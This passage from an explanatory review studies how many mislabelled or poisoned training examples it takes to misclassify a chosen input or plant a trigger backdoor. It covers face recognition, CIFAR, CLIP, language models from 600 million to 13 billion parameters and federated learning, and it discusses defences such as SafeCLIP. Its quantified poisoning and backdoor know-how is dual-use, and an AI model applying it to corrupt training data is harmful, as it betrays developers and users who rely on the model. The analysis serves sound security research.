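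The number of patterned images needed therefore depends on the pattern and the network, and is not always ten times the number of near-copies. On VGG-Face, 11 images of random noise worked, which is closer to five near-copies than to fifty patterned images.

### How often training used the poisoned images

The balanced sampling of 90 images per person in each epoch makes it possible to estimate how often DeepID trained on the poison. If the target person has 470 correctly labelled images and the attacker adds m, the expected number of poisoned images drawn per epoch is

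90 × m/(470 + m)

With five copies, DeepID would have trained on a poisoned copy an average of 0.95 times per epoch, or about 430 times over 450 epochs. The following figures are estimates, since Chen and colleagues did not report how many images each target person had.

| Poison count | Poisoned images drawn per epoch | Total over 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | about 430 |
| 57 | 9.7 | about 4,400 |
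| 115 | 18 | about 8,000 |
| 577 | 50 | about 22,000 |
| 1,154 | 64 | about 29,000 |

The numbers could differ considerably from run to run. Five copies would come up about three times per epoch for a target person with 150 correctly labelled images, and about once in three epochs for one with 1,500. The average of 470 is slightly too high because it includes the images set aside for testing and for making poison. On the other hand, the totals may be too high because Chen and colleagues kept the version of the network that did best on the test images, and that version may have come from an earlier epoch.

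The sampling also limits the effect of extra poison. Each epoch draws at most 90 images labelled with the target's name, so increasing the poisoned images from 57 to 1,154, about 20 times as many, increases the number of them drawn per epoch less than sevenfold. With 1,154 poisoned images, only about 26 of the 90 are genuine pictures of the target.

The five near-copies are more usefully compared with the correctly labelled images of the person whose face the attacker used. In every epoch, DeepID trained on 90 of those images and about one mislabelled copy. It still learned the wrong name for the copied image, even though many of the 90 probably came from the same video as that image. Someone simply counting the images with the right and wrong names would have expected the opposite.

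The copies were also rare within each epoch. Assuming batches of 128 images, an epoch would have about 900 batches, and only one or so would contain a poisoned copy, whereas the trigger attacks in *Homeopathic Learning* needed about one poisoned example per batch. Hundreds of epochs may have made up for this rarity, since the network trained repeatedly on the same five images.

This is one reason to be careful about applying the figure of five to other systems. A network that makes only three passes over its data, without resampling, would train on five copies 15 times in total. VGG-Face needed much less repetition than DeepID, about 47 times over its 50 epochs, but it started with features that already distinguished faces well. Chen and colleagues tested only these two network designs, both from 2017 or earlier, on one collection of faces. Their experiments do not separate the effect of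 the number of copies from the effect of training on each copy many times.

### How fifty became the figure for copies

Chen and colleagues mention only the attack with around 50 poisoned samples in their abstract, with a success rate above 90%. The figure of five appears later, in the introduction and results. A reader who relied on the abstract could easily think every version of the attack needs 50.

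Bhagoji and colleagues describe dirty-label poisoning as adding copies of the input that the attacker wants the network to misclassify, but they mistakenly say this works with "around 50 poisoned samples", citing Chen and colleagues. In the cited experiments, that figure is for different faces that share a pattern, and the number for copies of one input is five.

Shafahi and colleagues also say that the attack used about 50 training examples, and that it requires the attacker to modify the input when the system is in use. That is true of the pattern attack, but the five-copy attack worked on the original, unmodified photograph. Their own clean-label attack also used about 50 poisoned images, but this is a coincidence.

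A later survey, *Federated Learning in Mobile Edge Networks* (2019), states that dirty-label poisoning in federated learning achieves misclassification of "up to 90%" when a malicious participant adds around 50 samples, again citing Chen and colleagues. But their experiments used pooled training and had no participants. The survey also changes the success rate from the original "above 90%" to "up to 90%".

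Two other surveys of federated learning give no such number. *Threats to Federated Learning* (Lyu, Yu and Yang, 2020) defines the attack in nearly the same words as Bhagoji and colleagues but leaves out the count. *From Distributed Machine Learning To Federated Learning* (2020) refers to "one or more" mislabelled samples and states that with deep networks they normally produce a confident misclassification. This is reasonable to expect of a network that memorises its pooled training data, but the survey presents it in a discussion of federated learning.

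At least one survey, *Security and Privacy Issues in Deep Learning* (2018), reports both figures correctly: five samples among 600,000 training images for the single-photograph attack, and about 50 for the attack that uses patterns.

In pooled training, the mistake makes an attack on a single input seem to need ten times as many poisoned samples as it did in the experiments. In federated learning, it suggests that one participant with fifty samples is a serious threat, although Bhagoji and colleagues themselves got no effect from 1,000 copies.

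## Experiments that vary the number of mislabelled copies

Chen and colleagues tried only five copies in their attack on a single photograph. Measuring the effect of each extra copy requires training many networks on the same data with different numbers of copies. Tramèr and colleagues did this in *Truth Serum*, but to reveal whether a particular picture was in the training set rather than to cause misclassifications.

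### From one copy to sixteen

Tramèr and colleagues picked 250 target images at random from the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They gave each target a random wrong label and added 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 copies of it to the training data. They then trained 128 Wide-ResNets, a common type of image-recognition network, for 100 epochs. Each network trained on a random half of the original images, so about half of the networks also trained on any given target with its correct label.

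For one picture of a ship, they give the range of confidence in the true label.

| Mislabelled copies | Correct picture also in training | Correct picture not in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99–100% | 99.98–100% |
| 16 | 0.4–28.5% | 0–2.4% |

If a network reproduced the label frequencies, as Liu assumes a memorising network does, 16 wrong copies and one correct one would give the true label a confidence of 1/17, or about 6%. Without the correct copy, the true label would get zero. Both predictions fall within the measured ranges, but the fit is loose. By the same formula, a confidence of 28.5% would take about six correct copies against 16 wrong ones, and 0.4% would take less than a tenth of a correct copy. The networks differed only in their random starting points and their random halves of the data, so chance matters a good deal.

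For networks trained without the correctly labelled picture, a confidence of 2.4% in the correct label against 16 wrong copies corresponds to about 0.4 of a correct copy. By this crude measure, the thousands of other correctly labelled ships in the data together had less influence than one correct copy of the target.

Tramèr and colleagues also plot the confidences for four other images. Before poisoning, the ranges of confidence differed greatly between the five images. With 16 mislabelled copies of an image, roughly the same confidence threshold for all five separated the networks trained on the correctly labelled image from those that were not. This would be expected if the copies largely determine the network's answer and the image's resemblance to other images matters little.

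They do not report how often the networks misclassified the targets for any number of copies. For the ship with 16 copies, networks that had not seen the correct picture must have got it wrong, because at least one other class had a higher probability than the correct class, which had 2.4%. Networks that had seen it very probably got it wrong too, since the wrong label would have taken most of the remaining probability. The published confidences do not show whether two, four or eight copies would have been enough.

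### How many copies change the prediction

*Chameleon* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2023) came closer to measuring this. Its attacker also wants to know whether a picture was in the training set, but sees only the predicted label, not the confidence. The attacker therefore needs just enough mislabelled copies that a network gets the picture wrong if it never trained on the correctly labelled picture, but right if it did.

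To find that number, they added copies of a target one at a time and trained new networks after each addition. They stopped once the eight networks trained without the correctly labelled target gave its true label an average confidence of 15% or less. They did this for 500 random targets in each of three datasets: GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes), CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100 (100 classes). Each network was a ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs on half of a dataset.

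| Collection | Average copies needed | Extra errors on unseen images without poison |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 3.5 | about 1 percentage point |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.4 | about 15 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.6 | about 48 points |

The last column, which helps explain the averages, follows from another result in the same paper, the accuracy of an attack that assumes any misclassified picture was not in the training set. On CIFAR-100, the networks already misclassified about half of the pictures they had not trained on, so many targets needed no poison. Leaving out those targets raises the average to a little over one copy. The same rough correction for CIFAR-10 gives about 1.7 copies.

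Traffic-sign targets needed the most mislabelled copies, an average of 3.5. Networks recognised unseen signs almost as well as those they had trained on. Photographs of the same kind of sign look much alike, so the mislabelled copies probably had to outweigh many similar photographs with correct labels. The search stopped at six copies, so the true average could be higher if some signs needed more.

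No CIFAR-10 target needed more than four copies, and on CIFAR-100 the search ended after two. Chen and colleagues' attack may therefore have needed fewer than the five copies they used, although they used faces and a different network. An average confidence of 15% does not guarantee that all eight networks misclassified the target, because some could have classified it correctly while the others misclassified it with high confidence.

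These counts apply when the correctly labelled picture is absent from the training set. If it is present, a network that memorises should need two wrong copies, because one would only produce a tie. Chaudhari and colleagues do not give an average for this case, but two of their results fit the prediction. When they used the same number of copies for every target, one copy gave the best overall score for distinguishing networks trained with the correctly labelled picture from those trained without it. With too many copies, both kinds of network misclassified the target, so the attacker could no longer tell them apart by their predicted labels.

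They also derive a formula for the chance that a trained network classifies the target correctly. It assumes that training picks a network at random, favouring those that get more examples right, and that only copies of the target affect the answer. With one correct copy, m wrong copies and C classes, the chance is

1 / (e^((m − 1)/τ) + 1 + (C − 2)e^(−1/τ))

where τ measures the randomness of training. For ten classes and an illustrative τ of 0.25, the chance is 86% with no wrong copies, 47% with one and 2% with two. Without the correct copy, the formula becomes 1/(e^(m/τ) + C − 1), which gives 10% with no wrong copies and 1.6% with one. The 10% is far too low for a real network, which recognises most unseen photographs because it has learned from similar ones. The formula is therefore more useful for the effect of a correct copy than for the effect of neighbours.

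Attacks on a whole class can also need few labels, but their counts don't measure how many mislabelled copies it takes to change the prediction for one chosen input. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), changing 48 training labels from "truck" to "car" made a classifier mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars. Those 48 labels were 0.5% of the training set, the lowest share tested.

### Labels, near-copies and typical targets

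Tramèr and colleagues also varied the number of mislabelled copies per target. They measured the share of training pictures that the attacker could identify while wrongly naming only 0.1% of the pictures outside the training set. This share was 7% without poison, 1.75 times as high with one copy per target, and 59% with eight. The measure reflects how much the network's answer depends on a single correctly labelled copy, so it is only indirect evidence about misclassification.

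With four copies, the attack worked best when every copy had the same randomly chosen wrong label. Using the most likely or the least likely wrong class for every copy was slightly worse. Giving each copy a different wrong label was much worse, and could leave the attacker worse off than with no poison. Tramèr and colleagues explain that differing labels make the network spread its probability almost evenly over the classes.

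The choice of label might matter more for misclassification than it did here. If a sandal already looks a little like a sneaker, it is easier to make the model classify it as one, but not necessarily easier to detect whether the correctly labelled sandal was in the training set.

With eight copies per target, exact copies worked better than copies that were rotated, shifted or given random noise. This is consistent with the success of Chen and colleagues' slightly noisy faces, since a weaker effect per copy can still be enough to change the prediction.

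Tramèr and colleagues also tested an attacker who has only a similar picture, often of the same object from another angle. The attacker added four mislabelled copies of the similar picture and looked at the network's answer for it. The share of training pictures the attacker could identify fell by a factor of less than 1.6, so the correctly labelled original still noticeably affected the answer for the similar picture. A very close neighbour can evidently affect the answer much more than an ordinary member of the same class. The experiment does not show whether mislabelling one picture of an object makes the network misclassify another picture of it.

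Mislabelled copies helped the attacker most with typical pictures, although unusual ones remained easier to detect. Tramèr and colleagues selected the 5% of images whose presence in the training data was hardest to detect without poison, and four mislabelled copies raised the attacker's success on them from 0.1% to 43%. For the 5% that were easiest to detect, success was already 73% and changed little. Many of these were outliers, and some had doubtful labels in the original collection, such as a bird labelled "cat". A typical picture resembles many other correctly labelled images, so adding one correct copy of it normally makes little difference. With four mislabelled copies in the data, adding the correct copy made a large difference, which suggests that the similar images no longer determined the model's prediction.

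All these tests used many targets at once to save computation. With 16 copies each, 250 targets added 4,000 mislabelled pictures to a training set of about 25,000, and test accuracy fell from 92% to 88%. An attacker with one target would add only 16 pictures, or 0.06% of the data, so this loss of accuracy is a poor guide to how visible a single attack would be. A repeat with only 50 targets gave similar results, so the targets did not seem to reinforce one another.

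### One mislabelled example

A single wrong copy is the smallest possible dirty-label attack. To measure its effect, one can use a definition of memorisation by the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman, which Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, set out. For an example with input x and label t, it is

memorisation = P(f(x) = t when the example is in training) − P(f(x) = t when it is not)

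If a network always calls the sandal a "sneaker" after training on one mislabelled copy, and does so 2% of the time without that copy, the score is 0.98. A correctly labelled sandal might score close to zero, because the network would classify it correctly even without training on it.

Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, provide direct evidence that one mislabelled copy of an image can be enough. To test how much networks reveal about their training data, they trained a network on 500 mislabelled CIFAR-10 images and 49,500 ordinary ones. It gave all 500 mislabelled images their wrong labels. A second network, trained to imitate the first one's answers, gave those wrong labels only 5.28% of the time. The first network had learned the wrong labels as isolated exceptions, most of which did not carry over to the second.

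Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, used mislabelled images for a similar purpose. They included each image in training with a probability of one half, then tried to tell from the network's loss which ones it had trained on. At a 5% false-positive rate, they detected every mislabelled image used in training but only 6% of the ordinary ones, hardly better than guessing. The networks were Wide-ResNets trained without augmentation, the random cropping and flipping of images that many model owners use. Neither study varied the number of copies, but both show that networks of current standard designs readily learn a wrong label from a single copy.

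How quickly a network learns a wrong label depends on its earlier training. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022) took two trained networks of the same design and continued training each on a single picture of a deer labelled "cat". The network first trained on clean labels, which had a test accuracy of 95%, needed 99 steps to learn the wrong label. The one first trained on data with 50% label noise, which had an accuracy of 58%, needed only two.

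An attacker may therefore need several copies against an accurate network that trains only briefly, but the 99 steps are not an exact threshold, because each step trained on the deer alone. In ordinary training, the mislabelled copy is in a batch with many clean pictures, and other batches may undo part of its effect.

### Training length, augmentation and regularisation

Wrong labels usually take longer to learn than correct ones. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, gave 10% of CIFAR-10's training images a wrong label and trained networks for 50 epochs. Up to the 30th epoch, the networks predicted the assigned label for fewer than 20% of those images, and learned most of the rest later. An attacker relying on one mislabelled copy could therefore fail if the owner stopped training early.

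Maini and colleagues also found that the mislabelled 10% of images contributed about as much to the gradients as all the clean images together, so each mislabelled image had roughly ten times the effect of a clean one. The gradients from the two groups mostly pointed in opposite directions. This helps to explain how a few mislabelled copies can outweigh many correctly labelled neighbours. The network has already fitted the neighbours, so they have little effect on the weights until the mislabelled copies begin to change its answers.

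Early stopping is a traditional precaution against wrong labels, but a model's owner may see no need for it. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained five kinds of network to tell cats from dogs, using 6,144 pictures that included 1,228 of cars randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". After up to 2,000 epochs, every network gave the assigned label for all the cars. Accuracy on new pictures of cats and dogs stayed close to its best level, so an owner monitoring test accuracy would have had no reason to stop sooner.

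The networks learned these labels even though the training augmented the pictures. Each epoch randomly shifted every picture and flipped it half of the time, which allowed 162 versions of each. The result was the same when Boncoraglio and Zdeborová replaced the cars with randomly labelled cats and dogs, even though the training set also contained many correctly labelled pictures of the same animals. For one of the networks, they also varied the share of random labels from 10% to 80% and the size of the training set from 1,536 to 9,216 pictures. That network still fitted every random label within 400 epochs.

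Augmentation probably weakens or delays memorisation without preventing it. Dagréou and colleagues used augmentation and averaged the network's weights over time because mislabelled images were otherwise too easy to detect for a useful comparison. But Chaudhari and colleagues used random crops and flips throughout, and their CIFAR-10 targets still needed at most four copies.

Their networks also used weight decay, which discourages large weights. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová left it out, so their experiments alone could not show whether it would prevent memorisation. According to Zhao and colleagues' survey, earlier experiments found that neither weight decay nor dropout did much against mislabelled data. Stronger measures, such as capping the loss on each example, can limit the influence of a single example, but in Tramèr and colleagues' tests mislabelled copies still pushed confidence in the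 true label very low.

The way the owner selects training data can also change how many poisoned copies remain in it. Zhao and Zhang reduced CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images to 20,000 in two ways. Random selection kept about 40% of the mislabelled images. A method that prioritises images the network repeatedly learns and forgets kept 74%, because wrong labels are hard to learn. If these rates applied to five poisoned copies of one picture, about two would survive random selection and nearly four would survive the other method. However, several identical copies might be easier to learn than one, so the estimate of nearly four could be too high.

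## Very large training sets: does the count or the fraction matter?

An experiment on a single training set can't separate the effect of the poison count from that of the poison fraction, because each determines the other. In a set of 600,000 images, for example, five copies are always 0.0008% of the total. Finding out which one governs success requires training sets of different sizes. The widest range of sizes comes from models that train on millions of captioned pictures or billions of words.

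### Captions in place of labels

CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the other does the same for a caption. Contrastive training adjusts both networks on batches of captioned pictures so that each picture's embedding moves closer to that of its own caption and further from those of the other captions in the batch. The trained model can classify pictures without labelled examples. The user writes descriptions such as "a photo of a sandal" and "a photo of a sneaker", and the model picks the one whose embedding is closest to the picture's.

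A wrong caption acts like a wrong label. If the training set pairs the sandal photograph with captions about sneakers, training pulls the photograph's embedding towards the embeddings of those captions. The effect is less direct than mislabelling, because training can also fit a wrong pair by moving the caption's embedding towards the photograph's. If the photograph has several different captions, moving its one embedding is simpler than moving all the captions' embeddings.

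Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, tested this attack on two web collections of 3 million and 15 million captioned pictures. They chose target pictures at random, gave each a random target label from 1,000 classes, and added between 1 and 512 poisoned pairs. They trained 32 models for 30 epochs each. The attack succeeded 40% of the time with 3 poisoned pairs among 3 million, and 20% of the time with 15 among 15 million.

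Neither the count nor the fraction alone explains these two results. If only the count mattered, the attack with 15 pairs should have done better, because training used its poison 450 times, compared with 90 for the other attack. If only the fraction mattered, the two attacks should have done equally well, because both poisoned 0.0001% of the data. The larger collection may have contained more clean pictures that made the models more likely to put the target in its true class. But the collections also differed in their captions, all the targets came from the held-out part of the smaller one, and 32 models is a small sample for distinguishing 40% from 20%.

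Carlini and Terzis contrast their result with semi-supervised learning, where an earlier attack had to poison 0.1% of the data, a thousand times the share theirs needed. A semi-supervised model learns from a few labelled pictures and many unlabelled ones, whose labels it guesses during training. The attacker supplies only unlabelled pictures, so they can't label the sandal a sneaker. *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2024) describes how the attacker instead adds a series of pictures that blend a labelled example of the target class with the target. The model's guesses can then spread along the series to the target. This takes many more pictures than an attack that uses a few wrong captions. But the factor of a thousand compares fractions, and the difference in counts could be much smaller, since 0.1% of a set of 50,000 pictures is only 50.

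Yang and colleagues also write that poisoning CLIP takes a share of the training data four orders of magnitude smaller than poisoning a supervised model, meaning one that learns from labels. This comparison is misleading for dirty-label attacks because the usual supervised figure, about 1%, comes from clean-label attacks. Chen and colleagues' five mislabelled faces were 0.0008% of an ordinary labelled dataset, which is only about eight times the share for CLIP. Most of the difference therefore comes from whether the attacker controls the labels.

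To test count against fraction more cleanly, Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned pairs fixed and varied the training set from 50,000 to 3 million pairs. This attack was a backdoor triggered by a small patch. They measured its strength by how much more similar the embeddings of two patched pictures were than those of two ordinary pictures. With 300 poisoned pairs, the effect hardly changed as their share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75, it stayed strong up to a million pairs and weakened at two and three million. So extra clean data did little against an ample number of poisoned pairs, but weakened an attack closer to the minimum.

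Network size also mattered. A network with 1 million parameters (adjustable weights) never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with 30 million always did.

### Training methods that resist wrong captions

These counts describe the training methods of 2021. Yang and colleagues found that in ordinary CLIP training with 0.01% of the pairs poisoned, the model could no longer distinguish poisoned pairs from clean ones after a single epoch. Their method, SafeCLIP, therefore first trains the image and text networks separately, so that the sandal photograph ends up near other sandals before the model connects it with any caption. It then matches pictures with captions only where the two already fit well, and gradually adds more pairs.

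The SafeCLIP experiments used 16 target pictures and a poison fraction of 0.05%. On training sets of 1 million and 3 million image-caption pairs, models trained the ordinary way misclassified 15 of the 16 targets, and models trained with SafeCLIP misclassified none. If the poison was divided equally, each target had about 31 poisoned pairs in the smaller set and 94 in the larger.

A later method gives many pictures a new caption during training. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, compare parts of each picture with the words of 10,000 candidate captions and use the best match. On three collections, this reduced the attack's success rate from 69–94% to 0–6%. SafeCLIP's rates in the same comparison were 6–25%, higher than Yang and colleagues had reported. More poison might explain the difference,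 but Zhang and colleagues give the poison fraction as 0.05% in one place and 0.5% in another.

Both papers test only preset fractions of wrong captions, so they don't establish how many it takes to poison a protected model. They do show that three wrong pairs in 3 million don't poison every model that learns from captions.

### Language models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters

Language models allow a test over a wider range of training-set sizes, because developers usually train larger models on more text. A common rule, named after the Chinchilla model, is to train on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. Under this rule, if an attack had to poison a fixed fraction of the text, it would need more than 20 times as many poisoned documents for a model with 13 billion parameters as for one with 600 million.

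Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each of the eight combinations of model size and training set size, and ran every version three times.

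The poison taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000.

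| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents | Training text per poisoned document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million tokens |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 160 million tokens |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million tokens |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 1 billion tokens |

The timing of the backdoor also suggests that clean text did not strongly dilute the poison. The poisoned documents were spread evenly through training, so by the halfway point every model had trained on about half of them, but the largest models had trained on far more clean text. Strong dilution would have delayed the backdoor in the largest models, but the backdoor began to work at a similar stage of training for all sizes.

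However, the results don't prove that the number is exactly constant. The threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents, so it could have risen from just over 100 to just under 250 without changing which attacks succeeded. The amount of text grew 43-fold across the experiment, so the threshold would then have grown roughly as the fourth root of the data. The experiment does rule out growth in proportion to the data, which would have required 43 times as many documents.

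The count may also stay nearly constant because two effects cancel out. More clean text could weaken the poison, while a larger model learns more from each example. When training from scratch, Souly and colleagues varied the amount of text at most fourfold for any one model size, so the near-constant count is best established for models that grow along with their data. A small model trained on far more text than the 20-token rule recommends might need more poison.

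### Changing only the amount of clean data

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, which makes it easier to vary the data while keeping the model the same. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on English questions and answers. In the poisoned examples, the question contained a trigger and the answer was in German. The fine-tuning sets contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, each used once.

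At all three training set sizes, the model answered in German more than 80% of the time once the set contained between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest set but 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. Most versions of the experiment were run two or three times, and many of those with 100,000 examples only once, so small differences between the three sizes could easily have gone unnoticed.

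They also searched for a formula that fitted these results. With m poisoned examples among n in total, it is

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^m)

As m grows, the exponent 0.9^m shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 100%. Solving for the m that gives 80% yields

m = ln(ln(n/2) / ln 1.25) / ln(1/0.9)

Here n appears inside a logarithm of a logarithm, so m grows extremely slowly with n. Increasing the set from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises m by only about 17%, and increasing it to a billion raises m by about 35%. The formula is less useful for estimating m itself. It gives 32 to 37 examples for the sets Souly and colleagues tested, well below the 50 to 90 they measured, perhaps because the published constants are rounded. They warn that many other formulas would fit about as well.

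*SilentCall* (2026), a study of a different backdoor, gives evidence that the count matters more than the fraction. It reports 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a success rate of 90%, even when 750 made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

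The threshold in *SilentCall* is roughly ten times the number of poisoned examples that Souly and colleagues needed for German answers. The experiments differ in the model, the learned behaviour and the success rate they require, and it isn't clear which difference matters most. The number needed can evidently vary greatly between attacks, even when it stays nearly constant as clean data grows.

### A proposed explanation

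In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) offer a mathematical reason why small fractions can be enough. They analyse a single artificial neuron that learns to separate two classes. The attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a fraction π of the examples in one class and flips their labels. If the neuron can only take a weighted sum of its inputs, the attack's success depends on π × α². If it can also develop a feature that detects the trigger, success depends on π × α⁴.

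In the first case, an attacker who poisons a hundredth as many examples needs a trigger ten times as strong. In the second, a trigger about 3.2 times as strong is enough. Experiments with small neural networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 confirmed that networks able to learn new features could be poisoned with weaker triggers.

Seddik and Seddik regard this as consistent with the near-constant counts in language models, but it doesn't fully explain them. For a trigger of fixed strength, both formulas require a fixed fraction of the training data to be poisoned. The poisoned share fell about 22-fold from Souly and colleagues' smallest model to their largest. By the second formula, the trigger would have had to act about 2.2 times as strongly on the largest model as on the smallest. Larger models may well pick out a trigger more sharply, but the theory covers only one neuron and doesn't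 predict how this changes with model size.

### What changes the number

The number of examples needed for the German-answer attack ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, which had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data.

Souly and colleagues found that crowding poison into batches increased the number of poisoned examples an attack needed. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They filled 10%, 25% or 50% of certain batches with poison. In a more extreme test, they used batches made up entirely of poison. The attack worked well after four of these batches, which amounted to about 4,100 poisoned examples because each batch contained 1,024.

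A few hundred poisoned documents scattered among millions would rarely land in the same batch, so crowding is mainly a reason for caution when comparing experiments.

With the learning rate held constant, the all-poison batches worked equally well a quarter of the way through Pythia's original training, halfway through and almost at the end, so earlier clean training gave the model no noticeable protection. Further clean training slowly reduced the German switching over at least 1,700 steps, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier batches.

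Examples that directly contradict the poison weaken a backdoor much faster. After poisoning GPT-3.5-turbo with 90 or 180 examples, Souly and colleagues trained it further on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these greatly weakened the backdoor, and 100 brought its success rate below 30%. An owner who doesn't know what the poison trains the model to do can't choose such examples so precisely.

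Ordinary later training may not remove a backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a backdoor from the first stage of training survived clean later stages and was stronger in a model with 4 billion parameters than in one with 0.6 billion.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Besides its regression model, in which clean data strengthens a trigger, *Homeopathic Learning* reports experiments on real networks. In one, the experimenters fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model instructed to answer in German. Every request for these lists contained the name Michael. After training on these lists alone, the model never answered in German. When the experimenters added 100,000 ordinary lists, whose requests contained other names or no name, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt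 mentioned Michael and never otherwise.

Adding more poisoned lists did not make up for a lack of clean ones. With no clean lists, twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German answers at most 4% of the time. When the total was fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest with 30% of them poisoned and disappeared when all of them were poisoned.

The same paper reports a similar result with wrong labels. The experimenters put a white patch on handwritten digits from 0 to 4, labelled them all "7", and tested the classifier on other digits with the patch. It classified 9.8% of these as 7. When the training data also included correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%.

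These results don't fit well with a rule based on either the count or the fraction alone, because the attack grew stronger while the poison count stayed the same and the fraction fell. The clean examples had to resemble the poisoned ones but lack the trigger, so the effect depends on the content of the clean data as well as the amount.

### Attacks for which the fraction matters

The fraction matters more when the attack has no trigger. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) poisoned training data with text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, with poison making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They measured how often each model assigned a sentence a higher probability with the favoured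 name than with the rival's.

Larger shares of poison had stronger effects, but a given share had roughly the same effect across model sizes, especially at the higher shares. At a 0.01% share, the smallest model would have trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens and the largest on 5.2 million. If only the count mattered, the largest model should have changed far more than the smallest.

A plausible reason is that ordinary text about the two companies counteracts the poison, and a larger training set contains more of that text. A rare trigger phrase appears in hardly any ordinary text, so there is little to counteract the poison.

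After clean instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, while those with 709 million parameters or more kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that backdoors survived later training better in larger models. So whether a larger model helps an attack last may depend on whether the attack has a trigger.

General damage also depends on the fraction. Halder and colleagues described this dependence with power laws, using larger fractions than backdoor studies do.

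### How far the results apply to a single target

The language-model attacks that needed a nearly constant number of poisoned examples were all backdoors with a trigger. They are evidence about how clean data affects a fixed amount of poison, but they don't show how many mislabelled copies would change the answer for one chosen input. The figures of 250 documents and 50 to 90 fine-tuning examples are therefore not estimates of the number of copies needed.

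Even for backdoors, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the figure of 250 applies only to gibberish, a very simple behaviour, and to models much smaller than the leading ones. The figure also counts only documents that reach training. Graf and colleagues estimate that text an outsider tried to add to a random web page would end up in the final training set only about 0.13% of the time. They also found that gibberish poison did not survive when a developer had the web text rewritten before training.

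The direct evidence at this scale for copies of a single picture comes from Carlini and Terzis, who compared training sets of 3 million and 15 million pairs and found the larger one harder to poison. Whether the same would hold for the sandal photograph probably depends on how many correctly labelled copies and close neighbours of it the extra data contains.

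## One poisoned participant among ten: why a thousand copies failed

In most of their experiments, Bhagoji and colleagues had one of ten participants manipulate the update it sent to the server. They also tested whether ordinary data poisoning would work instead. The malicious participant added mislabelled copies of the sandal photograph to its own data and then trained as usual.

The experiment used a small three-layer image-recognition network, which reached 91.7% accuracy in pooled training. Each of the ten participants received 6,000 Fashion-MNIST pictures at random, so each had about 600 sandals. In every round, all ten trained for five epochs on their own pictures. Training ended when the global model, which the server builds from the participants' updates, reached 91% accuracy or after 40 rounds, whichever came first.

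The malicious participant added as many as 1,000 copies of the sandal under the label "sneaker". The copies were exact in one version of the test and slightly noisy in another. The global model never classified the sandal as a sneaker in either version.

The thousand copies were a very large dose, making up one seventh of the malicious participant's 7,000 pictures and 1.6% of all 61,000. Chen and colleagues' attack on face recognition worked with five copies, about 0.0008% of the training data. Too little repetition can't explain the difference either. With five epochs per round, the malicious participant trained on a copy 5,000 times in each round, compared with an estimated 430 times in all of DeepID's training.

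Bhagoji and colleagues give a correct but incomplete explanation for the failure: the server scales down the malicious participant's update. With ten equal participants, only a tenth of that update reaches the global model.

### Pooled training scales the copies down too

As McMahan and colleagues showed, federated averaging equals pooled training if each participant takes a single step per round on all its data. The reason is that the aggregation weights cancel. Let g(z) be the gradient of the loss on example z. Participant i, with lᵢ examples, sends the update

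δᵢ = −η × (1/lᵢ) × (sum of g(z) over its own examples)

The server multiplies this by the aggregation weight αᵢ = lᵢ/l, where l is the number of examples held by all participants together. The lᵢ cancels, and the weighted sum of the updates is

Σ αᵢ δᵢ = −η × (1/l) × (sum of g(z) over everybody's examples)

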